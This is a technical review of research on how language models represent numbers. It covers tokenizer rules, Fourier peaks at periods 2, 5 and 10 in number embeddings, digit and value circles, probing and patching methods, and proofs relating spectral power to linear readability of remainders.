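# Periodic and digit-wise circular structure in the number-token embeddings of language models

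## Number tokens, embeddings and the methods used to read them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, punctuation marks and numbers. For each token the model stores a vector, a list of many learned values, and everything it computes about a text starts from these vectors. Number tokens are treated the same way as words, so nobody enters the value of "375" by hand. Training adjusts the vector for "375", along with all the others, until the model predicts text well.

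When placed in numerical order, the resulting vectors for 0 to 999 nonetheless show patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. In some planes, the ten values of a decimal digit sit around a circle like the hours on a clock, and along some directions the vectors move steadily as the number grows. These patterns may help explain how models add and compare numbers, but a pattern may result more from how the software splits numbers into tokens than from any arithmetic. The model also may not use a value in its own calculation, even if an outside tool can extract that value from a vector.

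### How tokenizers cut numbers

A tokenizer turns text into tokens. Tokenizers are usually built with byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes in relation to arithmetic. The procedure starts with single characters, adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This compresses words well but splits numbers inconsistently. For example, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not, and two four-digit numbers may be split in different places.

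Many later models therefore split numbers by a fixed rule. A single-digit tokenizer, such as Mistral 7B's, gives every digit its own token, so 375 becomes "3", "7" and "5", and 12345 becomes five tokens. A three-digit tokenizer, such as Llama 3's, has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, including 375, and breaks longer numbers into groups of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025) inspected the output of Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer and found that it groups digits from the left, so 12345 becomes "123" and "45".

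When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, the value a token represents depends on how many digits follow it. The token "123" stands for 123 hundreds in 12345 and 123 thousands in 123456. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups from the right, so 12345 becomes "12" and "345", and each full group of three, counted from the right, always fills the same decimal places.

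| Tokenizer | 375 | 12345 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit | 3 · 7 · 5 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 | Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 |
| Three-digit, from the left | 375 | 123 · 45 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 |
| Three-digit, from the right | 375 | 12 · 345 | Arcee Trinity Large |

Both rules remain in use. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) lists OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 as models with multi-digit tokenizers, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) adds OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Among newer releases, Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 mainly into groups of three, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026). Closed models are harder to check, but the token counts reported for Anthropic's Claude models in *Watermark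 Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) are consistent with three-digit groups.

The tokenizer also determines what a model has to produce. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. A model with a three-digit tokenizer reads four tokens, up to and including the equals sign, and must then produce "578" in a single step. A model with a single-digit tokenizer reads eight tokens and produces "5", "7" and "8" in successive steps, using the earlier digits as input for the later ones. Guessing at random among the valid number tokens gives either model a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the whole answer right, but the single-digit model has a 1 in 10 chance at each step and receives a separate correction for each digit during training. So if the number vectors of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B differ, the cause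 could be how the models read numbers, how they write them, or other differences in their training text and design.

### From the embedding matrix to the hidden states

The embedding matrix holds one learned input vector per token. In the medium-sized models that Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained with the Llama 3 tokenizer in *Convergent Evolution*, each vector has 1,024 coordinates, so the part of the matrix for numbers has 1,000 rows and 1,024 columns. The rows are not in numerical order. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 10, 11 and 12 at positions 605, 806 and 717 of the Llama 3 vocabulary. Since these positions don't indicate that 11 lies between 10 and 12, any numerical order in the vectors comes from training.

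As Shao and colleagues describe, the model looks up a token's row in the embedding matrix and then updates that vector layer by layer, each time adding the outputs of two components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP) transforms the information already at the position. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state. It has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so researchers can apply the same kind of measurement throughout the model.

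Llama 3 looks up a single embedding row for 375, and that row belongs to 375 alone. Mistral 7B looks up the rows for "3", "7" and "5", the same three it would use for 537. It therefore has no embedding of 375, and any representation of the whole number must arise in the hidden states. Because attention runs only backwards, the hidden state at the "3" cannot reflect the later digits, and the one at the "7" can combine only the first two. Only the hidden state at the "5" can reflect the whole number, after attention has brought in information from the other digits. Similarly, Llama 3 has no single embedding for 12345 and can combine its parts into the whole number only at the "45".

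Because a number can span several tokens, researchers conventionally read it from the hidden state at its last token. Levy and Geva (2024) do this in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, which compares Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B. They leave the first few layers out of their averages because the model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a multi-token number. Fu and colleagues likewise read numbers up to 999,999 from the last token at a middle layer. Statements about the embedding matrix over 0 to 999, by contrast, make sense only for models that have a token for all or most of those numbers. GPT-2's byte pair vocabulary has tokens for 819 of them.

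### Remainders and the Fourier transform

The remainder after dividing n by T is written n mod T. For 375, the remainder is 1 mod 2, 0 mod 5, 5 mod 10 and 75 mod 100. As n increases, n mod T repeats with period T. For example, n mod 10 runs from 0 to 9 and then starts again. If the vector for n reflects n mod T, some part of it must also repeat with period T, and the discrete Fourier transform is the standard tool for finding such repetition.

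Take one column of the embedding matrix and arrange its 1,000 entries in the order 0 to 999. The transform rewrites this series as a sum of waves, where wave k completes k full cycles over the thousand numbers. Its frequency is k/1000 and its period is 1000/k. Writing v(n) for the whole vector of number n, and N for 1,000, Fu and colleagues compute

F(k/N) = (1/√N) · Σ v(n) · exp(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

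The power at frequency k/N is the squared magnitude of F(k/N), summed over all columns. Because the entries are real numbers, waves k and N − k have equal power, so a plot only needs to run to k = 500, which corresponds to period 2. A Fourier peak at period T means that the power at frequency 1/T is well above the power at neighbouring frequencies.

If a column depends only on the units digit, so that 5, 15 and 375 all have the same entry, its peaks can occur only at the harmonics of period 10. Each n can be written as 10m + r, where r is the units digit and m runs from 0 to 99. For each fixed r, the transform contains the sum of exp(−2πikm/100) over all m. If k is a multiple of 100, every term equals 1 and the sum is 100. For any other k, the terms spread evenly around a circle and cancel. The column can therefore have power only at k = 0, 100, 200, …, 900, which are the frequencies 0, 1/10,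 2/10, …, 9/10. The zero frequency is the average, and the frequencies above one half mirror those below, which leaves the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2.

How the power divides among the frequencies depends on the feature. A column that holds +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones has all its power at period 2. A smooth wave with one cycle per ten numbers has all its power at period 10. A column that holds 1 when the units digit is 7 and 0 otherwise has equal power at all ten frequencies. Equal peaks at all five periods may therefore come from one column that marks a single units digit, or from five columns that each hold a wave of one period. These two cases cannot be distinguished from the total power at each period.

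The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are evidence only about the last digit. The tens digit contributes nothing to them because it stays constant through each run of ten numbers, such as 370 to 379, and a wave of period 10, 5 or 2 sums to zero over such a run. A column that depends only on the tens digit has its power at other frequencies that are multiples of 1/100, starting with 1/100 (period 100).

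### Digit circles and value circles

Several studies report that numbers lie on circles, but they do not all mean the same circle. On a digit circle, one decimal digit d sits at the angle 2πd/10, which places neighbouring digits 36 degrees apart. Levy and Geva look for one such circle for each decimal place. On a value circle of period T, the whole number n sits at the angle 2πn/T. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe numbers with value circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 together with a straight line for size, a shape they call a generalized helix. (At period 2 the circle shrinks to two opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd.)

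For the units digit the distinction disappears, since a value circle of period 10 ignores everything except the last digit. For the tens digit it matters:

| Number | Units-digit circle | Tens-digit circle | Value circle, period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 0° | 252° | 252° |
| 375 | 180° | 252° | 270° |
| 379 | 324° | 252° | 284.4° |
| 380 | 0° | 288° | 288° |

On the tens-digit circle, 370 and 379 fall at the same point, and 380 is 36 degrees from both. On the value circle of period 100, 370 and 379 are 32.4 degrees apart, and 380 is 3.6 degrees past 379. A digit circle suggests that the model handles a number as a string of separate digits, while a value circle suggests that it handles the number as a continuous quantity that wraps around.

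Reading the tens digit correctly does not show whether a model has a digit circle or a value circle. A perfect value circle of period 100, with no digit circle, would also allow a correct reading. Rotating the value circle back by 16.2 degrees would put every number within 16.2 degrees of its tens digit's position on a digit circle. Digits are 36 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest digit would always give the right answer. Establishing a digit circle requires checking that numbers with the same tens digit, such as 370 and 379, fall at the same point.

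### Probes and held-out numbers

A probe is a small model trained to read some property from another network's vectors. The simplest is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If it can sort number embeddings by remainder mod T, the remainders are linearly separable. A circular probe maps the vector to a plane and reads the answer from the angle. A Fourier peak does not guarantee that either probe will work. Fu and colleagues prove that embeddings can have a strong peak at period T even when no linear classifier does appreciably better than chance.

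A probe's accuracy on the numbers used for training means very little, because a linear classifier can fit any labels, even random ones, to a thousand points in a space of 1,024 dimensions, barring coincidences in the points' positions. The probe therefore has to be tested on numbers left out of training. Levy and Geva train on 1,800 of the first 2,000 positive integers and test on the other 200. Fu and colleagues split the number tokens into ten parts, test on each part after training on the other nine, and repeat the procedure for three random seeds.

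Reading a number's exact value is harder than reading a remainder, such as its units digit. If 375 is in the test set, a probe for the units digit still trains on 5, 15, 365 and many other numbers with the same answer. A probe for the value has no training example with the answer 375, because each model has just one vector for each number, as Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. An ordinary classifier cannot predict a class that was missing from its training data, but their sinusoidal probe can, because it assigns every integer a fixed code of sine and cosine values in advance and learns to match vectors to codes. They test the probe on twenty successive held-out portions and require it to choose among all the number tokens, including those absent from training. As a control, they confirm that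 accuracy falls to zero when they substitute random vectors or shuffle the embeddings among the numbers.

A random split is a harder test for some properties than for others. The neighbours of 375 have different units digits, so a probe that can only place 375 near 374 and 376 can't determine its last digit. Those neighbours do share its hundreds digit, so a probe could usually get the hundreds digit of a held-out number right from its approximate size, even if the embedding doesn't represent digits.

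Scores also need a common scale, since a coin toss gets half of all remainders mod 2 right and only a tenth of remainders mod 10 would come out right by guessing. Fu and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which for T equally common classes is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ is 0 for chance accuracy and 100% for perfect classification, so an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 10% for parity and 50% for the units digit. A probe that does worse than chance has a negative κ.

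### Reading a value and showing that the model uses it

A perfect score on held-out numbers shows only that the probe can decode the information. The model may compute its answer from some other part of the vector. A failed probe is not conclusive either, because Baeumel and colleagues caution that probes measure whether information can be decoded, not whether it is present, and a different kind of probe might succeed.

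To test whether a model uses the structure a probe finds, researchers change the model's internal vectors in a way that should have a specific effect on its output if their account is right. Levy and Geva give the model a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with 375. At an early layer, they reverse the hidden state along the two directions of the tens-digit probe. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, which is the same as adding 5 and dropping any carry, so the 7 should become a 2. An answer of 325 would be good evidence that later layers take the tens digit from this plane. If the model still answered 375, the result would be harder to interpret, because the digit might also exist elsewhere in the vector or might already have moved to another position before the change.

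Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Kantamneni and Tegmark run a model on an addition problem and save the hidden state at the first number. They then run it on a problem with a different first number, insert the saved vector, and measure how much the score of the first problem's answer rises. To test their helix, they insert the vector that the fitted helix predicts instead of the saved one. If this raises the score nearly as much, the helix captures most of what the model uses for the task. Because a description with enough free terms could fit any vector, they compare the helix with alternatives of similar complexity, including a polynomial in the number and a set of principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most.

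### Where the interest began

The search for circles in number vectors grew out of work on very small models. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Liu and colleagues with finding, in 2022, that one-layer transformers generalize on modular addition when they learn circular representations. Transformers are the attention-based design behind most current language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, then worked out the whole procedure one such model uses to add. They trained it to add two numbers mod 113, with one token per number and 30% of all possible pairs as training data. The model first memorized those pairs and began to solve the rest only after around 10,000 passes through the data.

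In the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix over the 113 number tokens, only six frequencies had appreciable size, and later parts of the model made significant use of five of them. In effect, the embedding places each number on five value circles. Later parts of the model use the addition formulas for sine and cosine to turn the angles of a and b into the angle of a + b, and then score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each of the five frequencies k. All five waves peak together only at the correct remainder. Interventions supported this account, since removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

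Circles suit that model's task because its numbers wrap around at 113. Ordinary text has no such modulus, so it was more surprising when Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong components of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many general language models.

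## Fourier spectra of embedding matrices across model families

Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, and used its embeddings for the 521 number tokens from 0 to 520. GPT-2 has tokens for 819 of the numbers below 1,000, so 520 is probably where the unbroken run ends, although they describe it as the largest number with its own token. The run needs to be unbroken because the Fourier transform treats the rows as evenly spaced. If 521 were missing and 522 took its place, the even numbers after it would sit in odd positions, which would blur the short periods.

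In this Fourier transform, wave k has period 520/k. Waves 52, 104, 208 and 260, which have periods of exactly 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, were outliers. Period 10/3, the remaining harmonic of the units digit, is not listed as an outlier, although it would be as strong as the others if the embeddings only marked each of the ten digits separately. Its absence suggests that some features of the last digit, such as whether it is even, are stronger than others. Consistent with this, the numbers in a two-dimensional map of GPT-2's embeddings clustered by size and by whether they were multiples of 10.

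It is unclear whether this spectrum comes from the pretrained GPT-2 XL or a fine-tuned copy. The text presents it as evidence about pretraining, but the figure's caption calls the model fine-tuned, which elsewhere in the paper means trained further on addition questions. Any extra training probably did not create the peaks. Several other pretrained models had similar spectra over the same 521 numbers, and when Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2 XL architecture from random weights on addition questions alone, its embeddings had no outliers at short periods.

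### The same peaks in other kinds of model

Fu and colleagues extended the comparison to systems that work quite differently from GPT-2 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every one.

| Kind of system | Examples |
|---|---|
| Transformer language models | GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Other language models | Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM, Kimi-Linear |
| Word embeddings | GloVe, FastText |

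Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and xLSTM carry forward a running summary of the text instead of applying attention to earlier positions. Kimi-Linear replaces most of its standard attention with a form that takes less compute. GloVe and FastText, from the 2010s, do not generate text. They give each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it, and they treat a number such as 375 as a word.

To put these systems on one scale, Fu and colleagues divide the power at each frequency by the median over all frequencies. This removes differences in vector length and overall size, but a peak can then look tall either because the periodic signal is strong or because the rest of the spectrum is weak.

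All the systems in the table have separate vectors for hundreds of numbers. Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 use single-digit tokenizers, so they have only ten such vectors, for the digits 0 to 9. Apart from the constant average, the Fourier transform of ten rows contains only the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, so there are no neighbouring frequencies to compare a peak with. The finding therefore cannot extend to these three models.

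### Peaks without a model

Fu and colleagues also computed a spectrum without using a language model. They counted how often each number token from 0 to 999 occurs in about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, split by the Llama 3 tokenizer. They ordered the 1,000 token frequencies by the number each token represents and treated them as a single column of an embedding matrix. The spectrum of this column also has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

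This is probably because people write round numbers more often than others. If every multiple of 10 occurs slightly more often than its neighbours, the excess forms a spike every ten numbers, which adds equal power at all five periods of the units digit. An excess at multiples of 5 adds power at periods 5 and 2.5, and an excess of even numbers adds power at period 2.

Larger numbers generally appear less often in text, but this decline could not produce such peaks. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* describes the decline with a power law, count(N) ∝ N^α, fitted to counts of the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four pretraining corpora. Such a smooth curve has most of its spectral power at the lowest frequencies and no isolated peak at period 10.

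Token counts also differ from how often people write each number. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 2015 into "201" and "5", so every mention of a year in the 2010s adds to the count for 201.

Token frequency is a poor predictor of a number's last digit, since 7 is far more common than 907 even though both end in 7. Linear classifiers given only token frequencies did no better than chance at predicting any remainder that Fu and colleagues tested. Yet an embedding matrix with one strong direction for how common each token is would have the same Fourier peaks as the token frequencies, even if its other directions had no periodic structure. Fu and colleagues' training experiments later confirmed that token frequencies alone are enough to produce the peaks. A peak at period 10 in a released model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about arithmetic.

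### How closely models agree

Two models could have peaks at the same periods and still arrange the numbers quite differently. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured the agreement between models more directly in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, using the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight models have a token for every integer from 0 to 999.

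One of the two measures Štefánik and colleagues use is representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each model, they compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of number tokens, which gives 499,500 values for 1,000 numbers. They then take the rank correlation between two models' lists of values. They compare these similarities rather than the vectors themselves because the fifth coordinate in Llama 3, for example, doesn't correspond to the fifth in OLMo 2. A high score means that pairs of numbers with similar vectors in one model tend to have similar vectors in the other.

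For every pair of models, numbers scored higher than 1,000 random word pieces that all the vocabularies share. The Phi models matched the others less well. The higher scores are good evidence that the models arrange numbers alike, but not specifically that the arrangement is periodic. Two models would also score well if both kept numbers of similar size together, or separated one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

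The other measure compares the strongest frequencies in two models. Štefánik and colleagues reduce each model's embeddings to their principal components, apply the Fourier transform and rank the frequencies by magnitude. They then list the top k frequencies for each model and divide the count of frequencies on both lists by the count on either. Two lists of 63 that share 60 entries would score 60/66, or about 0.91. At k = 63, every pair of models scored exactly 1 for numbers, while random word pieces scored lower.

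Štefánik and colleagues computed the lowest score among all pairs of models for each k, then chose 63 because it was the highest k at which that lowest score was still 1. This choice guarantees the perfect agreement at 63, so the agreement can't count as a separate test that the models passed.

The rule's high cut-off of 63 is informative, because two random selections of 63 frequencies out of 500 would share only about eight. The score also can't drop sharply just above the cut-off. At k = 64 each list gains one entry, so the score is at least 63/65, or about 0.97. These eight models appear to have the same few dozen dominant frequencies.

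The units digit accounts for only five of those frequencies. Many of the others could come from a steady trend with number size. Such a trend has its power at the lowest frequencies, declining in the same order in any model, so models that share it will agree on much of the list even without periodic features. The tens digit could add more frequencies, at multiples of 1/100. The score also ignores order within the list, so a frequency that ranks first in one model and sixty-third in another counts as full agreement.

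The comparison with random word pieces distinguishes numbers less clearly than the result at k = 63 suggests. At small k, the random pieces also showed some agreement. Štefánik and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because a piece found in several vocabularies has to be fairly common, which limits what kind of word fragment it can be. Above k ≈ 250, the random pieces agreed more than the numbers did. Štefánik and colleagues reply that a few frequencies hold much of the magnitude for numbers, whereas the random pieces have a much more even spectrum. This is a reasonable answer, because the ranking for numbers is mostly noise beyond the dominant frequencies. But it makes the concentration of magnitude in a few frequencies stronger evidence than the overlap score, which adds less than its perfect value implies.

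### The exception of OLMo 2 32B

Kadlčík and colleagues had earlier studied the same three families and found that one model, OLMo 2 32B, had less regular number embeddings than the others. They plotted the first 16 principal components of each model's number embeddings against the numbers. In most models the curves look like fairly regular waves, but in OLMo 2 32B they show little regularity. In the Fourier transform of a regular model, a few frequencies rise above a low background, but in OLMo 2 32B the background was noticeably higher. Their sinusoidal probe also did poorly on this model.

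Its arithmetic was nonetheless good. Kadlčík and colleagues asked eight models, without worked examples in the prompt, to add pairs of numbers below 500 and to subtract pairs below 1,000. These are the error rates for six of them:

| Model | Regular waves in the embeddings | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Yes | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Yes | 1.12% | 0.36% |
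| OLMo 2 13B | Yes | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Little | 0.05% | 0.37% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Phi 4 15B | Yes | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Only Phi 4 made fewer addition errors than OLMo 2 32B. In subtraction, OLMo 2 32B did slightly worse than the 7B model but still got only about one answer in 270 wrong. OLMo 2 1B had the waves but got more than a fifth of the problems wrong. On this test, regular waves in the embeddings were neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate arithmetic.

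It isn't clear why OLMo 2 32B differs. Size alone can't be the reason, since Kadlčík and colleagues found clear waves in Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, has the usual peaks. OLMo 2 13B has the waves too, so the model family alone doesn't explain the difference either.

Part of the difference may come from how the spectra were measured. Kadlčík and colleagues kept only 128 principal components before taking the Fourier transform, then recorded each frequency's largest contribution to any one component. Fu and colleagues summed the power over all the original columns. A periodic signal in directions where the embeddings vary little would count in the sum but could disappear when the weaker components are dropped. OLMo 2 32B might also build periodic features in its later layers, and these would not appear in the embedding matrix.

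Kadlčík and colleagues concluded that the exception casts doubt on how far the findings of Zhou and colleagues generalize. Štefánik and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later wrote that models converge universally on sinusoidal representations of numbers. But they do not discuss OLMo 2 32B, and Fu and colleagues include no OLMo model in their published comparison, so neither result resolves that doubt. The pattern is very common among models with multi-digit number tokens, but "universal" is too strong.

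### What a spectrum leaves out

Summing the power over all the columns hides how the periodic signal is arranged. If one column holds cos(2πn/10) and another holds sin(2πn/10), together they place the ten units digits at distinct points around a circle. If the second column holds another copy of the cosine instead, the summed power spectrum is the same, but the numbers lie on a line. On that line, the units digit 1 shares a point with 9, 2 with 8, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6, so 371 and 379 get the same point.

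The sum also doesn't show whether other variation obscures the period-10 signal. Numbers that end in 7 differ in size, frequency and context. These differences can obscure the signal if they lie along the directions that carry it, but would interfere little along other directions. Fu and colleagues prove that a strong peak can exist without readable remainders, and they found an example in an LSTM, an older recurrent design. Trained on the same text as a transformer, the LSTM developed more power at the periods of the units digit, but linear classifiers recovered remainders from its embeddings no better than chance.

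A spectrum describes only the embedding matrix, so it cannot show whether later layers use the periodic signal. A wave that every later layer ignored would produce the same peak as one the model relied on for arithmetic. GloVe's vectors, for example, have the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even though GloVe has no later layers and does no arithmetic.

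## Mathematical results on spectral peaks and circular embeddings

The total power at the harmonics of period T measures how far apart the average embeddings of the remainder classes lie. For T = 10, the classes are the ten groups of numbers that share a units digit. Fu and colleagues use this fact in their Theorem 1 to conclude that power at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read n mod T. They prove correctly that it is not sufficient, but their claim that it is necessary is too strong as stated. A narrower version covers the probes they use.

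### What the power at period T measures

Suppose T divides N, as 10 divides 1,000. Each remainder r then has a class of N/T numbers. Write μ_r for the average vector of that class and μ for the average of all N vectors. Two matrices describe how the vectors spread:

S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ, summed over the T classes

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (v(n) − μ_r)(v(n) − μ_r)ᵀ, summed over all n, with r = n mod T

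The between-class scatter S_B records how the class means spread around the overall mean. The within-class scatter S_W records how individual numbers spread around their own class mean. The trace of either matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries and gives the total variance over all directions. Finally, Φ_T is the total power at the harmonics of period T, leaving out the zero frequency:

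Φ_T = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T − 1)/T)‖².

At the frequency ℓ/T, the factor exp(−2πiℓn/T) is the same for every number in a class, so the sum over numbers reduces to a sum over classes:

F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) · Σ μ_r · exp(−2πiℓr/T), summed over r from 0 to T − 1.

The individual vectors have dropped out, and only the class means remain. A Fourier transform preserves total squared length up to a constant, so adding the squared magnitudes for ℓ = 0 to T − 1 gives (N/T) · Σ ‖μ_r‖². The term for ℓ = 0 is N‖μ‖². Subtracting it leaves

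Φ_T = (N/T) · Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖² = N · Tr(S_B).

Fu and colleagues prove this identity, Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N, as Lemma 4. A remark in their main text misstates it as Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N, which is off by a factor of a million for 1,000 numbers, but their proofs use the correct version. They also show that the power at the remaining frequencies sums to N · Tr(S_W). A spectrum therefore determines how much of the total variance lies between the classes and how much lies within them, but not the directions of either.

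Φ_10 includes the power at periods 2 and 5, so it can be large even when the embedding does not distinguish all ten digits. If an embedding encodes only whether a number is even, the class means for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 coincide, and so do those for the odd digits. Φ_10 is then above zero, but the best possible classifier identifies the units digit correctly only 20% of the time.

### A peak without readable remainders

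The size of Φ_T means little by itself, because multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies Φ_T by 100 without making any remainder easier to read. To show that power is not sufficient, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single coordinate:

v(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · ⌊n/10⌋,

where ⌊n/10⌋ is n/10 rounded down. The number 375 sits at 5A + 37B. Over 0 to 999, every units digit occurs once with each value of ⌊n/10⌋, so the B term has the same average in all ten classes and cancels from the differences between them. This leaves μ_r − μ = A(r − 4.5), from which S_B = 8.25A² and Φ_10 = 8,250A², whatever the value of B.

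But B determines whether a linear classifier can identify the last digit. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 3, those ending in 1 lie between 5 and 8, and so on. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, one per digit, which is enough to classify every number correctly.

When B is greater than 9A, each run of ten numbers ends before the next begins, so the numbers lie along the line in their usual order and their units digits repeat from 0 to 9 a hundred times. Wherever the classifier puts its intervals, it gets one number right in each complete run of ten, plus at most one extra at each of the nine boundaries, for a total of at most 109 correct answers out of 1,000, or 10.9%.

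The condition B > 9A makes the proof work but nearly removes the peak, because a larger B raises the power at the neighbouring frequencies. For this embedding, the power at period 10 is about (10A/B)² times the power at those frequencies, and this ratio is at most 1.23 when B exceeds 9A. At B = 10A, v(n) equals A · n, a number line with no peak, even though Φ_10 has not changed.

Smaller values of B give proper peaks. At B = 0.03 a linear classifier can still read the digit, but at B = 5 and B = 31 the limit of 10.9% applies despite the peak:

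| B, with A = 5 | Power at period 10 relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best linear accuracy | Best accuracy by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | About 2.8 million times | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | About 100 times | At most 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 31 | About 2.6 times | At most 10.9% | 100% |
| 50 | Equal | At most 10.9% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues plot the cases B = 0.03 and B = 31. At B = 31 a non-linear method can still find the units digit, because dividing v(n) by 31 leaves a different remainder for each digit. For 375, v(n) is 1,172, which leaves a remainder of 25, and only numbers ending in 5 leave that remainder. At B = 5 the digit is lost, because the 1,000 numbers share only 109 positions and the numbers at any one position all end in different digits. No method can get more than one number right at each position. A tall peak can therefore occur even when a linear probe misses the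 digit, or when no method could recover it from the embedding.

### Readable remainders without a peak

If Φ_T is zero, all the class means coincide. Fu and colleagues infer that no linear probe can then do better than chance, but accuracy depends on more than the means. Take six numbers with one coordinate each:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(n) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

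The values for the even numbers average 0, and so do the values for the odd numbers, so Φ_2 is zero. Yet a linear classifier with a threshold at zero, which labels negative values even and positive values odd, gets 0, 1, 2 and 3 right and 4 and 5 wrong. Four correct out of six gives a κ of 33%.

Ordinary training would not find this threshold. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing concepts from embeddings, shows that class means are equal exactly when no linear predictor improves on the best constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is the penalty that training minimizes, and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression is convex. With a convex loss, a predictor's average penalty over a class is at least the penalty for its output at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, the predictor therefore does no better than if it gave its output at that mean every time. Logistic regression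 fitted to the six numbers above ignores the coordinate and gives even and odd a probability of 50% each.

Fu and colleagues' linear probes are logistic regressions, so the claim of necessity holds for them, in the sense that training on the full set of numbers would gain nothing. The claim does not hold for every linear classifier, and it places no limit on non-linear ones.

Trained embeddings will rarely have a Φ_T of exactly zero, and a small Φ_T does not prevent a linear classifier from recovering the remainder. For example, if one column holds 0.001 for even numbers and −0.001 for odd ones, a linear classifier can separate them perfectly using that column alone, however large the other columns are. The spectrum summed over all columns may still show no visible peak at period 2, so the lack of a peak is not good evidence that a linear classifier cannot recover a remainder.

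### Why direction matters

A linear probe can choose which directions to read. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, looks for the direction u with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance, (uᵀS_B u)/(uᵀS_W u). Let λ be that highest ratio, and let w_max and w_min be the within-class variances along the noisiest and quietest directions. If w_min is above zero and the space has at least T − 1 dimensions, Fu and colleagues show that

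Φ_T / (N · (T − 1) · w_max) ≤ λ ≤ Φ_T / (N · w_min).

The upper limit is reached if all the between-class variance lies along the direction with the least within-class variance. The lower limit holds because the T class means span at most T − 1 dimensions, so at least one direction has at least 1/(T − 1) of their variance, and the within-class variance along it cannot exceed w_max. The two limits differ by a factor of (T − 1) · w_max/w_min. The ratio w_max/w_min is the condition number of S_W, and when it is large, the power spectrum barely constrains λ.

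For example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates, with within-class variances of 100 and 0.01. Even numbers have a mean of +1 and odd numbers a mean of −1 in only one coordinate. The power spectrum is the same whichever coordinate that is, but λ differs. If it is the coordinate with variance 100, λ is 0.01, and with Gaussian noise the best threshold classifies about 54% of numbers correctly. If it is the coordinate with variance 0.01, λ is 100 and the best threshold makes almost no errors.

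The one-coordinate counterexample fails for a different reason. Its condition number is always 1 because it has only one direction. At B = 5, the digit is unreadable because variation in ⌊n/10⌋ obscures it, and this variation appears in the spectrum as high power at other frequencies. In a space with many directions, the spectrum may not show the problem.

Fu and colleagues' LSTM shows the problem in a trained model. It had 12 layers and, like the transformer they compared it with, used the Llama 3 tokenizer and embeddings of 1,024 coordinates. Its Φ_10 was larger than the transformer's, but its λ was only about a hundredth as large. These are the κ values of the linear probes on held-out numbers:

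| Model | Even or odd | Units digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| LSTM | Near 0% | Near 0% |
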